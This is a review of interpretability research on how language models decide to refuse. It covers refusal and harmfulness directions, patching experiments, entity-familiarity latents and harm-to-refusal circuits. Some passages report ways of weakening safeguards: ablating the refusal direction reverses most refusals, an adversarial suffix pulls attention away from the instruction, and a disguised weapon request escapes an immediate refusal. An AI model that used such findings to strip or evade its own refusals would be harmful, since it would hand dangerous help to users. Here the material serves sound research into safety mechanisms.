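*Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even very strong steering along a harm-recognition axis produced no additional refusals in a model without the components that carry its separate refusal axis. This result and the finding that harmfulness steering causes refusals both fit a chain in which recognised harm leads to refusal through a further step. If that step is missing, steering the recognition adds no refusals.

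The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions also varies by layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found them most alike around layer 12 and furthest apart between layers 20 and 28. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction for the closely related Llama-3 8B from layer 12, at the token immediately after the user's instruction. That direction may therefore have overlapped substantially with the harmfulness direction, and strong activation along it at layer 12 would be poor evidence that a refusal was already determined.

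### More than one way to refuse

Models also decline requests that are ambiguous, that exceed their abilities or that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over missing information or abilities.

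Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused. At the strengths tabulated for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences, but weaker steering showed the same overall trade-off, although the non-safety directions took effect slightly more gradually. The wording of the refusals did vary with the direction. Directions from requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it was an AI, while those from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

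Sparse dictionary features may explain why pushing along any of the different directions raises refusal in general. Joad and colleagues found a small core of these features that were active across many kinds of refusal, plus many others that belonged to one style or subject. The directions could be different mixtures of features that all include the core.

Removal tests support both the shared and the separate parts. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, models still refused about 30 to 50% of the non-safety requests. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds reversed 70 to 87% of refusals in a shared test pool, while removing a direction from a single kind mostly reversed less than a quarter. The results for safety refusals are harder to reconcile. The paper reports that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated these refusals, but in the shared pool, removing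 it reversed only 2 to 14% of refusals.

A single direction can therefore control refusal effectively, but it doesn't fully explain how the model refuses. So a direction fitted on harmful requests may be unreliable for predicting when a model will decline a question because it lacks the answer. Even when the model's activations have a low projection onto that direction, the model may still be about to decline through features the direction misses.

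### Tracing the signal from the harmful word

The experiments with directions begin at the end of the instruction. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to follow the signal from earlier in the prompt. They ran Qwen2.5-3B on pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", and copied vectors from the harmful run into the harmless one. Each test patched one token position in three neighbouring layers, and succeeded if the model refused the harmless request.

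The two runs are identical before "bomb", so patches there could have no effect. At "bomb", patches caused refusals from the lowest layers upwards, as expected, since a low-layer patch there amounts to changing the word. At the next token, the question mark, low-layer patches had no effect and middle-layer patches had their strongest effect. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly returned at the last one. Across 40 pairs of prompts the pattern was similar, and the effective layers were higher for tokens further from the harmful word.

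Hu and colleagues interpret the peak after the harmful word as the place where the model constructs the refusal. The timing is convincing, but the interpretation is less so. A middle-layer vector at the question mark probably also describes what the user wants to make. Copying it could therefore cause a refusal by giving later positions the information that the request concerns a bomb, even if the vector contains no decision to refuse. The peak would then reflect harm recognition, which would agree with what Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the instruction.

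A patch that mainly affects the first word of the reply can also fail to produce a refusal, because a compliant reply can start with the same word. At some positions, patches made the model begin with "I'm" but continue with "happy" instead of "sorry". If this also happens at the final position, where the model generates its first word, it would help to explain the weaker effect there.

Attention has to carry the signal to the final position. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that added most to the refusal direction at the last token. These heads normally attend to the instruction. When an adversarial string after the instruction drew their attention away, their contribution dropped sharply and the refusal signal fell to about the level of a harmless request. This is evidence from only one string and one small model, but it shows how information about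 harm can remain at the instruction without producing a refusal at the end.

### Attention and MLPs

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the roles of attention and the MLP within each layer in 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each pair was a base model, trained only to predict text, and the chat model made from it by further training. The researchers first trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using only what attention or the MLP had added. In all 36 models, the probes did better on average with attention's additions, and the advantage was largest in the early layers.

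They then measured how much each part changed the lean towards refusal. Their score has the same form as $G$ above, but they applied it to middle-layer vectors through the logit lens. With $h'_\ell$ again standing for the vector between attention and the MLP, the two contributions are

$$W^{\text{Attn}}_\ell = G(h'_\ell)-G(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad W^{\text{MLP}}_\ell = G(h_\ell)-G(h'_\ell)$$

Weng and colleagues subtracted each contribution's average over harmless prompts from its average over harmful ones, so that a general preference for words like "Sorry" would cancel out. In all 18 chat models, the MLPs' total contribution across layers was larger than attention's.

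The further training did not systematically improve the probes, which means that base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts. But it increased the MLPs' net contribution to refusal in every pair of base and chat models, and shifted it towards the upper layers. The top quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution in base models and 64% in chat models. Safety training seems mainly to connect the existing distinction between harmful and harmless prompts to a new output, refusal.

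An intervention supports that connection. Changing attention in lower layers shifted the final refusal score, and holding the later MLPs at their original outputs removed much of the shift. Doing the same for later attention removed substantially less.

However, $G$ compares words, so a late rise in it doesn't have to mean a late decision. The MLPs in the top quarter might be turning a choice made in lower layers into the words "I'm sorry". This would also explain why Foo and Lee found the strongest dependence at 61% of the depth, below the layers where Weng and colleagues found most of the writing.

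### A decision without a single location

Layers above the one where a probe detects harm can still change whether a model refuses. *SafeDepth* (2026) tested this in a model that can skip layers. A probe at layer 16 strongly identified the requests as harmful. In six cases, skipping one higher layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and in one case, running a layer that the model had skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Skipping a layer disturbs many processes at once, so these cases don't identify which computation determines the outcome.

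Experiments have mostly failed to trace the decision to refuse to a single component. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) studied harmless requests that a model wrongly refused. For each attention head tested, the experimenters copied its output at the final position from an answered prompt into a refused one. The most effective heads reversed 3 of 49 refusals, and no head reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. By contrast, steering the whole residual stream at layer 30 alone cut wrongful refusals from 55% to about 18%. Most likely, many heads and layers contribute, so replacing one head's output seldom changes the result. The stage at which the decision becomes fixed may also differ between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that in some models it is fixed at the layer that reads the harm, while in others it is fixed earlier or remains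 reversible.

The layers where the model chooses the words of a refusal are easier to locate. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, all beginning "I'm sorry, but I", to find the layer at which "sorry" became the top prediction. "Sorry" never ranked first before layer 22 of 28, but it did in 14 cases at layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23. The word that starts the actual refusal, such as "cannot", was less consistent, ranking first in 10 cases at layer 22 and in 15 at the last layer.

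Howard and colleagues applied a simple classifier to the vector at the final prompt position, before the model had written anything. It separated future refusals from other replies almost perfectly in all seven models they tested. They conclude that the refusal precedes its wording. This is clearly right in terms of token order, because "sorry" comes after "I'm" and the model chooses it in a later forward pass. Token order does not show whether the decision also forms at a lower layer. Howard and colleagues state that the logit-lens result does not identify a causal decision point, since it shows only when certain words become the leading predictions.

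Qwen2.5 models with 28 layers allow a rough comparison between refusal and recall. In Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful and harmless requests are separable by layer 8, and refusal depends most on the refusal direction at layer 17. In Qwen2.5-7B, Rana found that recalled answers become readable at the final position around layer 20, and "sorry" becomes the top-ranked word at layers 22 and 23. By these figures, a recalled answer appears after the model detects harm and before it selects the words of a refusal. It is unclear whether the answer appears before or after the decision to refuse, because removing the refusal direction has a large effect both below and above layer 20. The figures also come from different prompts, some from spoken harmful requests and others from trivia questions, and none of these experiments measured recall and refusal on the same question.

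## Recognising a name switches off "I don't know"

Chat models also decline harmless questions, such as questions about a person they have no information on. These refusals might depend on recall, though not necessarily recall of the requested fact. The vector at a person's name can indicate that the name is familiar before the model moves any particular fact about that person to the final prompt position. Experiments since 2024 suggest that in some models this familiarity suppresses a default tendency to say "I don't know".

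### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with the name Michael Batkin, which the model doesn't recognise. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". Text of this form nearly always names a sport next, so a guess is a reasonable continuation. But when a user asked the same question in the chat format and requested a one-word answer, the model apologised and wrote that it couldn't find a definitive record of Batkin.

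The diagram for the first token of the apology shows two parallel routes. In one, features for sports activate features that push the model towards naming a sport. In the other, which is stronger, a group of "can't answer" features pushes it towards "I apologize". Features that respond to almost any chat-formatted prompt activate this group directly, so refusal appears to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names increase the group's activation. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate these unfamiliar-name features, so they too are probably active whenever a name appears.

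The model answered the same question about Michael Jordan with "Basketball". Here, features specific to Jordan activated more general features for known entities and known answers. These inhibited the "can't answer" features, leaving them inactive or weaker than in the Batkin run. On this account, the model declines to answer about Batkin because no recognised name has suppressed the default "can't answer" features, so it doesn't have to detect that Batkin is unknown.

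Lindsey and colleagues tested the account by changing the features in the real model.

| Name in the question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Strengthen the known-answer features | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan | Suppress the known-answer features | The model sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | Strengthen the unfamiliar-name features | No refusal |

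The first two results fit the proposed circuit. The third fits less well, although the known-answer features may outweigh the unfamiliar-name features when the name is as famous as Jordan's. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their diagrams can't show any part that works by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, because the method holds attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run.

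### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2, an open model family from Google. They had the base model complete facts about roughly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest.

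They then examined the residual stream at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a sparse dictionary method whose features they call latents. For latent $j$ in layer $\ell$, let $f^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j}$ be the share of known names on which it is active, and $f^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j}$ the share of unknown names. The difference measures how well the latent picks out known names:

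$$s^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j} = f^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j}$$

Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown names. To find latents that work for names in general, Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the four types. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores of the best latents rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The known latent they selected is in layer 13 and the unknown latent is in layer 15.

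The unknown latent is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the song title "Turquoise Submarine", so a small change to a famous name is enough to trigger it. On ordinary web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the latent's activity and how predictable a token was, which suggests it doesn't merely respond to tokens that are hard to predict. It also misses many unfamiliar names. Of 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, 53% activated the unknown latent and 6% activated the known one. If the unknown latent were the only trigger for refusal, the model would not decline questions about the songs that didn't activate it.

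The autoencoder learned its latents from the base model, but they also affect the chat model. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown latent's direction from the end of the name to the end of the prompt, the chat model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Refusals fell sharply when they edited the weights so that no component could write along this direction. Adding the known latent reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a distinction the base model already made, much as Weng and colleagues found for harmful requests.

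The effect of steering doesn't grow steadily with its strength. The unsteered model answered "Berlin, Germany" when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. At a strength of 200 it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player. Ferrando and colleagues used strengths of 400 to 550 for their counts, about twice the length of the residual stream vector.

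Only part of the pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the unknown latent raised refusals and removing it lowered them, but adding the known latent did not lower them. If the known latent inhibited refusal, adding it should have lowered refusals, because the model refused often enough on unknown names to leave room for a drop.

### The effect on attribute extraction

Familiarity may also control how much the model retrieves. In Gemma 2 2B, head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20 help extract attributes. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". Ferrando and colleagues found that both heads attend more strongly from the final position to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown latent at the name lowered this attention even for known names, and adding the known latent raised it for unknown ones.

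They compared these effects across the higher heads with those of ten random latents. The known latent raised attention significantly more than all ten in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and more than seven of the ten in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown latent lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 9B, it did so for only one of the ten, but a different unknown latent worked better.

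An unfamiliar name could therefore leave the default refusal in place and also reduce how much information the final position takes from the name. The second effect would limit what the model retrieves even before a refusal forms.

In Gemma 2 2B, the known and unknown latents appear at the name in layers 13 and 15, and the two heads read from it in layers 18 and 20, so recognition fairly clearly comes before attribute extraction. But it may come after subject enrichment. The models that Hochman and colleagues tested had finished processing a name by about a fifth of the depth on average, whereas the best latents in Gemma appear from about 35%. If Gemma resembles those models, many facts about a person are already available at the name by the time the model recognises it.

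### A familiar name with a missing fact

If familiarity alone suppresses refusal, the model will answer a question about a familiar person even when it lacks the requested fact. For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The guess is plausible because Karpathy works on deep learning, the paper's subject. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

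For Batson, the "can't answer" features were active and the known-answer features were not. Strengthening the known-answer features made the model invent an answer. For Karpathy, several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Michael Jordan run were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these known-answer and known-entity features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became active again and the model refused.

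A claim of preemption needs this kind of evidence, but here recognising the name stopped the refusal. The ImageNet paper was a guess the model could make once the refusal had stopped, so the case doesn't show an answer preempting a refusal.

Familiarity is available before the answer, but the order of the layers alone doesn't establish that the switch can't depend on the answer. In Ferrando and colleagues' completion prompts, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the film's title comes before the request, so a latent at the title can't reflect whether the model knows the director. In the question about Karpathy, however, "Name one paper written by" comes before the name. The vector at "Karpathy" could have reflected whether the model knew one of his papers, but the known-answer features became active anyway.

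The Karpathy example is therefore better evidence than the timing, but it doesn't explain why the features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan. Karpathy may be less familiar to the model, or the features may partly track whether an answer is available, but too weakly to prevent a guess. Measuring the same features on a question about Karpathy that the model can answer would help decide between these explanations.

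*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* contains only a few such examples, but other experiments also separate familiarity from accuracy. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters about famous, obscure and invented names. Two measures of the concentration of MLP activity distinguished famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The smallest model recognised names about as well as the largest by this test, but under lenient grading it gave correct answers for 6 of 42 famous athletes, compared with 33 for the largest. Correct and wrong answers about the famous athletes were much harder to tell apart, and no measure distinguished them consistently across the models.

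Some information about the answer's reliability does appear later in the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues took questions that Gemma 2B, an older chat model, had answered without refusing, and looked for latents at the chat markers after the question. The best latent distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It also responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. So the model still answered these questions even though, before it began to write, its activations contained a moderately useful signal of whether the answer might be wrong.

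*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the mechanism in Claude as seeming to operate separately from retrieving information about the entity. This is reasonable if "retrieval" means putting a particular fact in the reply. But the separation can't be complete, because features specific to Michael Jordan activate the known-entity features, and the model has to work out who the name refers to before the Jordan features can become active.

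### Testing the latents at their normal strength

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B whether the two latents also affect refusal at their normal values. They first reproduced the published effect. When they added the unknown latent at a strength of 400, from the name to the end of the prompt, the model refused to answer 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%.

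They then changed the latent only at the name's last token, on 400 new questions. Setting it to a high but natural value raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Setting it to the extreme value that the published steering reaches raised the share by 12 points, compared with 46 points when also steering the rest of the prompt. Much of the published effect probably comes from adding the direction after the name, where it may affect refusal directly rather than through recognition.

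Che and Li also exchanged values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Without these exchanges, Gemma declined more of the unknown-name questions by 28 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B by 45. The table gives the fraction of this difference that each exchange produced or removed. It covers the latents and a known–unknown direction, which is the difference between the two groups' means at the name's last token.

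| Exchanged signal | Unknown name's value copied into the known-name question | Known name's value copied into the unknown-name question |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown latent, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known latent, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Neither latent has any effect that is statistically distinguishable from zero. With 148 pairs of questions, the largest effect is a net change of about eight replies, so the test could have missed a modest contribution. But the result makes it unlikely that either latent alone is the switch.

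The results for the known–unknown directions fit the familiarity account better. In Llama, giving a known name the unknown name's value along this direction made the model decline nearly as often as it naturally does for unknown names. Giving an unknown name the known name's value hardly reduced refusals, perhaps because other signals also sustain them. In Gemma, removing the unknown name's value had a substantial effect, and adding it to a known name had a smaller one. Information about familiarity at the name therefore influences refusal in both models, though the direction doesn't account for the whole effect in either.

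Copying the known latent's value also failed to improve recall in a test with aliases. Gemma's accuracy is on average 11.2 percentage points higher when a question uses an entity's common name, such as the video game title "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it uses a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". When Che and Li copied the entire vector at the common name into the question with the alias, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. Copying only the known latent's value lowered it by 0.2 points. Ferrando and colleagues showed that a strong push on this latent moves attention towards the name, but its normal variation doesn't seem to explain when the model recalls a fact.

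*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap at the final prompt position. In the same chat model, a probe separated questions about real entities from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia", without error from layer 5 onwards. The difference of means was nearly perpendicular to a direction built from refusal words such as "cannot", with a cosine similarity of −0.06. This is weak evidence against a switch, since later layers could turn an unfamiliarity signal into refusal words. A bigger problem for the switch idea is that adding the difference of means made the model refuse less and invent more. Galeone and colleagues suggest that the difference of means mostly captures differences in how the prompts are built, which would make it a poor test of familiarity.

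### Models with a different default

Researchers have been able to read familiarity from the activations in every model family described here, including a much larger one. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a latent in the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B that distinguished known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81. But steering this latent did not help the model match its confidence to its knowledge, according to Che and Li, and removing several features together increased hallucination.

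Models vary much more in what they do with the signal. Brzezinka's Polish models refused only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, although two-thirds of those answers were about obscure or invented athletes. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise names, found that some models often reply that a name is unknown, while others never do and always produce a confident biography. A model can therefore register that a name is unfamiliar even if that signal has no working connection to refusal.

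The default may be reversed in Qwen3-1.7B. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked it 784 factual questions. It refused 147, all about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei found clear features for refusal, including one that promotes "As", the first word of the model's usual "As of my knowledge cutoff". He found no comparable features for wrong answers, where the strongest features concerned topic and phrasing. He concludes that this model tries to answer by default and needs a cue, such as a recent year, to refuse.

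The missing feature is the weaker part of that argument, because the dictionary came from the base model and captured only about half of the variation in the vectors, so it may have missed a signal for invented answers. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder found directions associated with inventing facts about unknown entities, and changed models' behaviour by steering along them. The pattern of refusals is stronger evidence, since a model that refuses by default should have refused at least some of the obscure questions.

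Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude and Gemma because Llama refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. That rate is consistent with refusal by default, but a strong response to recent dates could equally explain it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require intervening on the known-name signal.

Kazei suggests that a model's default comes from its later training. The Batkin example supports this. Claude guessed a sport in plain text but declined in the chat format, whose markers activate the "can't answer" features. Training also differs between models. For Llama 3, Meta generated refusals to questions the model had been answering confidently but wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent step in the reports on Qwen3.

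## What a model must know about a request before it refuses

A safety refusal can depend on successful recall, whereas a model may decline a question about an unfamiliar person because it recalls too little about them. Some requests are harmful only because of a fact that the user doesn't state, and the model has to retrieve that fact before it can recognise the harm. This fact need not be the information the user asked for, so a model could recall that a request is dangerous without recalling how to fulfil it.

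### A danger the request does not mention

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with two common household products that produce a toxic gas when mixed. The model refused. It was willing to advertise either product on its own, so neither name alone triggers a refusal, and nothing else in the request suggests harm. The refusal must depend on what the model knows about the combination.

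Claude's later training taught it to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced what caused the word "I". Simplified, their diagram has five steps:

1. Features for single words respond to "cleaning" and to the two product names, while other features register that a human is addressing an assistant.
2. The product names activate features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals.
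3. The danger features activate features for harmful requests.
4. The harmful-request features activate features for situations in which an assistant should refuse.
5. The refusal features promote "I" as the first word of the reply.

In practice, the boundaries between the groups in the last three steps are fuzzy. The second step is factual recall, because the prompt contains the product names but not the danger of combining them. The model can't retrieve that danger until it reaches the second name, since information never moves to earlier tokens.

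Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram by suppressing one group of features at a time in the real model. They set the features to a negative multiple of their normal values, which is a stronger change than setting them to zero.

| Suppressed features | Reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing the products | The advertisement, with a warning only later on |
| Harmful requests | Something closer to a public safety announcement |
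| Human and assistant context | An immediate warning instead of a refusal |

The first result shows that this refusal depends on recalling the danger. Without the danger features, the refusal features weakened and the model complied. The late warning probably appeared because the model's own reply named the products again, and Lindsey and colleagues suppressed nothing at those later tokens. The second result shows that the recalled danger can still shape the reply without the refusal. The third shows that the model also has competing features for warning the user, which the assistant context and the refusal features normally inhibit. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training towards a standard refusal created this inhibition.

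Some of the changes inside the model are weaker evidence than they appear, because the method fixes the altered features up to a chosen layer, so effects below that layer match the diagram automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's reply as the most important evidence. Those changes support the proposed order well, but only for one prompt.

### From particular dangers to refusal

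Other evidence suggests that the path from a particular danger to a general refusal is common. Lindsey and colleagues started from a general harmful-request feature and used the model's weights to find features that typically feed into it. Many of these input features represent particular harms, such as blackmail, and respond mostly to ordinary text, while the harmful-request features respond mainly to chats in which a user asks for something harmful. Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text, the general text a model first learns to predict, contained very few refusal features.

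Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them to refusal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) similarly found that OLMo-3-7B, an open Ai2 model with published training checkpoints, represented moral content well before it had its final refusal direction. After 1,000 training steps, a direction separating moral from neutral text already had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with its form at the end of pretraining. The chat model's refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model.

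Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether harm features activate refusal features in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They identified features that affect refusal for seven categories of harmful request. Some were common to all seven, and others were specific to particular kinds of harm. They then suppressed upstream harm features and measured the effect on the refusal features and on the model's tendency to begin its response with "I".

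| Model | Suppressed features | Suppression of refusal features | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In a separate test, Yeo and colleagues held the common features at their original values while changing the category-specific ones. In Llama, this mostly failed to prevent refusal, probably because the category-specific features act through the common ones and lose their influence when those are held fixed.

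A recalled concept can also turn an acceptable request into a refused one. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for such concepts at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B's chat version. They defined a refusal score $R$ as the component along the refusal direction at layer 15 and the final prompt position. For each sparse dictionary feature $i$, they then calculated

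$$RG_i = d_i^\top \nabla_x R$$

where $x$ is the layer 5 vector and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. A large positive value means that adding a little of the feature should strengthen refusal. On an ordinary question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, a feature for infectious disease scored highly. When Lee, Breck and Arditi added it to the prompt's tokens, the model refused and cited the risk of creating a dangerous pathogen.

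The researchers changed only the prompt's vectors, yet the reason the model stated in its reply matched the added concept. This makes it less likely that the model refused for an unrelated reason and invented an explanation afterwards. But the study covers three hand-picked prompts close to the border between refusal and compliance, and Arditi expects the method to give less interpretable results elsewhere. It also examines only layer 5, so it doesn't show where the model normally retrieves such concepts.

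Recognising a dangerous subject may not be enough to make a model refuse. Lindsey and colleagues studied a disguised request for weapon instructions that Claude did not refuse immediately. At first, features for the weapon and for a request for instructions were active, but they mostly did not activate harmful-request features. When the researchers strongly activated a feature for making the weapon, the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse at once. Activating general features for the weapon's name raised the probability of refusal to only 6%. The model had apparently not combined the subject with the requested action, which it needed to do before it could refuse.

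### The decision site at the end of the prompt

What the model recalls at a product name can affect the first word of the reply only by influencing a later position. Reblitz-Richardson studied this influence at a decision site, a chat-template marker at the end of the prompt, before the model's reply. The vectors there vary across prompts in far fewer ways than the vectors at the words of the request.

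The participation ratio measures this variation. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, then

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If variation is equal along 15 directions and zero along the rest, the ratio is 15. The measured ratio was 14.7 in OLMo, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, and the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B had a similar value. At the last token of the text itself, the ratios for the first three models were about 63, 97 and 42. Part of this difference is expected because the chat marker is the same token in every prompt, while the last word of a request varies.

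Directions with little variance barely affect the ratio but may still influence the output, so a low ratio does not mean the vector can carry only 15 pieces of information. OLMo's refusal direction is among the directions with the least variance. A recalled fact could likewise be present at this position and barely affect the ratio.

The narrow variation does make similarity between directions harder to interpret. With about 15 effective dimensions, a random direction should overlap with a three-dimensional moral subspace by about

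$$\sqrt{3/14.7} \approx 0.45$$

Known moral directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47 in OLMo, which is no better than chance. An overlap test at the decision site therefore can't show whether refusal uses moral content.

OLMo's refusal signal comes from many components. The attention head that contributes most specifically to it accounts for 11.7% of the heads' total, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supply about 38% of what the model writes along the refusal direction at this site. None of the ten leading heads carries mainly moral content or a clean copy of the harm signal.

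### Patching matched requests

To test what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson built pairs of similar requests with opposite moral content. In one pair, the first request is for help embezzling an employer's funds, and the second is for help handling them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request into the model's run on the other, then measured the change along two directions at the decision site, one for refusal and one for moral judgment. The judgment direction is the difference between the average activations before approving verdicts and those before disapproving verdicts.

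A full patch copies everything that differs between the requests. A restricted patch copies only the difference along the $k$ leading directions that separate moral from neutral text. The transfer for a signal $r$, either refusal or judgment, is

$$R_r(k) = \frac{\text{change in } r \text{ after the restricted patch}}{\text{change in } r \text{ after the full patch}}$$

A transfer of 1 would mean that these directions reproduce the entire effect. The results for OLMo pool 42 pairs for the refusal signal.

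| Moral directions copied | Refusal transfer | Judgment transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Refusal transfer levels off after three directions are copied, while judgment transfer keeps rising as more are added. Copying random directions transfers almost nothing. Copying only the harmfulness direction gives a refusal transfer of 0.33, slightly more than copying all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal depends on perceived harm and uses little of the moral content available for judgment.

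The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is incomplete. With a transfer of 0.33, the harmfulness direction leaves about two-thirds of the full effect unexplained, and the 16 moral directions leave about 76% unexplained. The matched requests differ in subject matter and wording as well as in moral content, so the remainder could include facts about the subject, the type of task or other cues that the experiment doesn't identify.

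The difference between refusal and judgment is also uncertain. A direct comparison using a three-dimensional moral subspace gives a difference of 0.21, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.39 and includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would resolve it. The refusal curve levelled off in the original 23 pairs and, less clearly, in 19 new ones. Both analyses used the same pairs for judgment, so the replication supports only the refusal curve.

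The measured refusal signal also may not closely track actual refusals. OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a graded test. In another test, which used 100 harmful requests, removing its refusal direction at layer 16 raised refusals from 62% to 78%. OLMo refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. A different form of removal eliminated refusals on the same kind of requests, so the direction affects refusals, but a change along it at layer 16 has no simple relationship to the change in the reply.

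Refusal and judgment may also interact more than the transfer results suggest. Removing the judgment direction made OLMo refuse 12 more of 100 harmful requests and answer none that it had previously refused. Removing random directions changed no decisions. Judgment might normally contribute to the decision, or the judgment direction might overlap with another signal that controls refusal.

### Llama uses broader moral content

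In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, moral directions transferred most of the effect on the refusal signal, about as much as they transferred for judgment. Reblitz-Richardson compared Llama with OLMo at layer 12, a relative depth of 0.38 in both models.

| Model | Refusal transfer at layer 12 | Judgment transfer at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In Llama, the harmfulness direction alone gave a refusal transfer of 0.59, so refusal appears to depend on moral information beyond a single harm signal. Adding more harm directions didn't explain the difference. Four of them captured about 21% of the moral directions that drove refusal, while four directions for positive or negative sentiment captured 24%.

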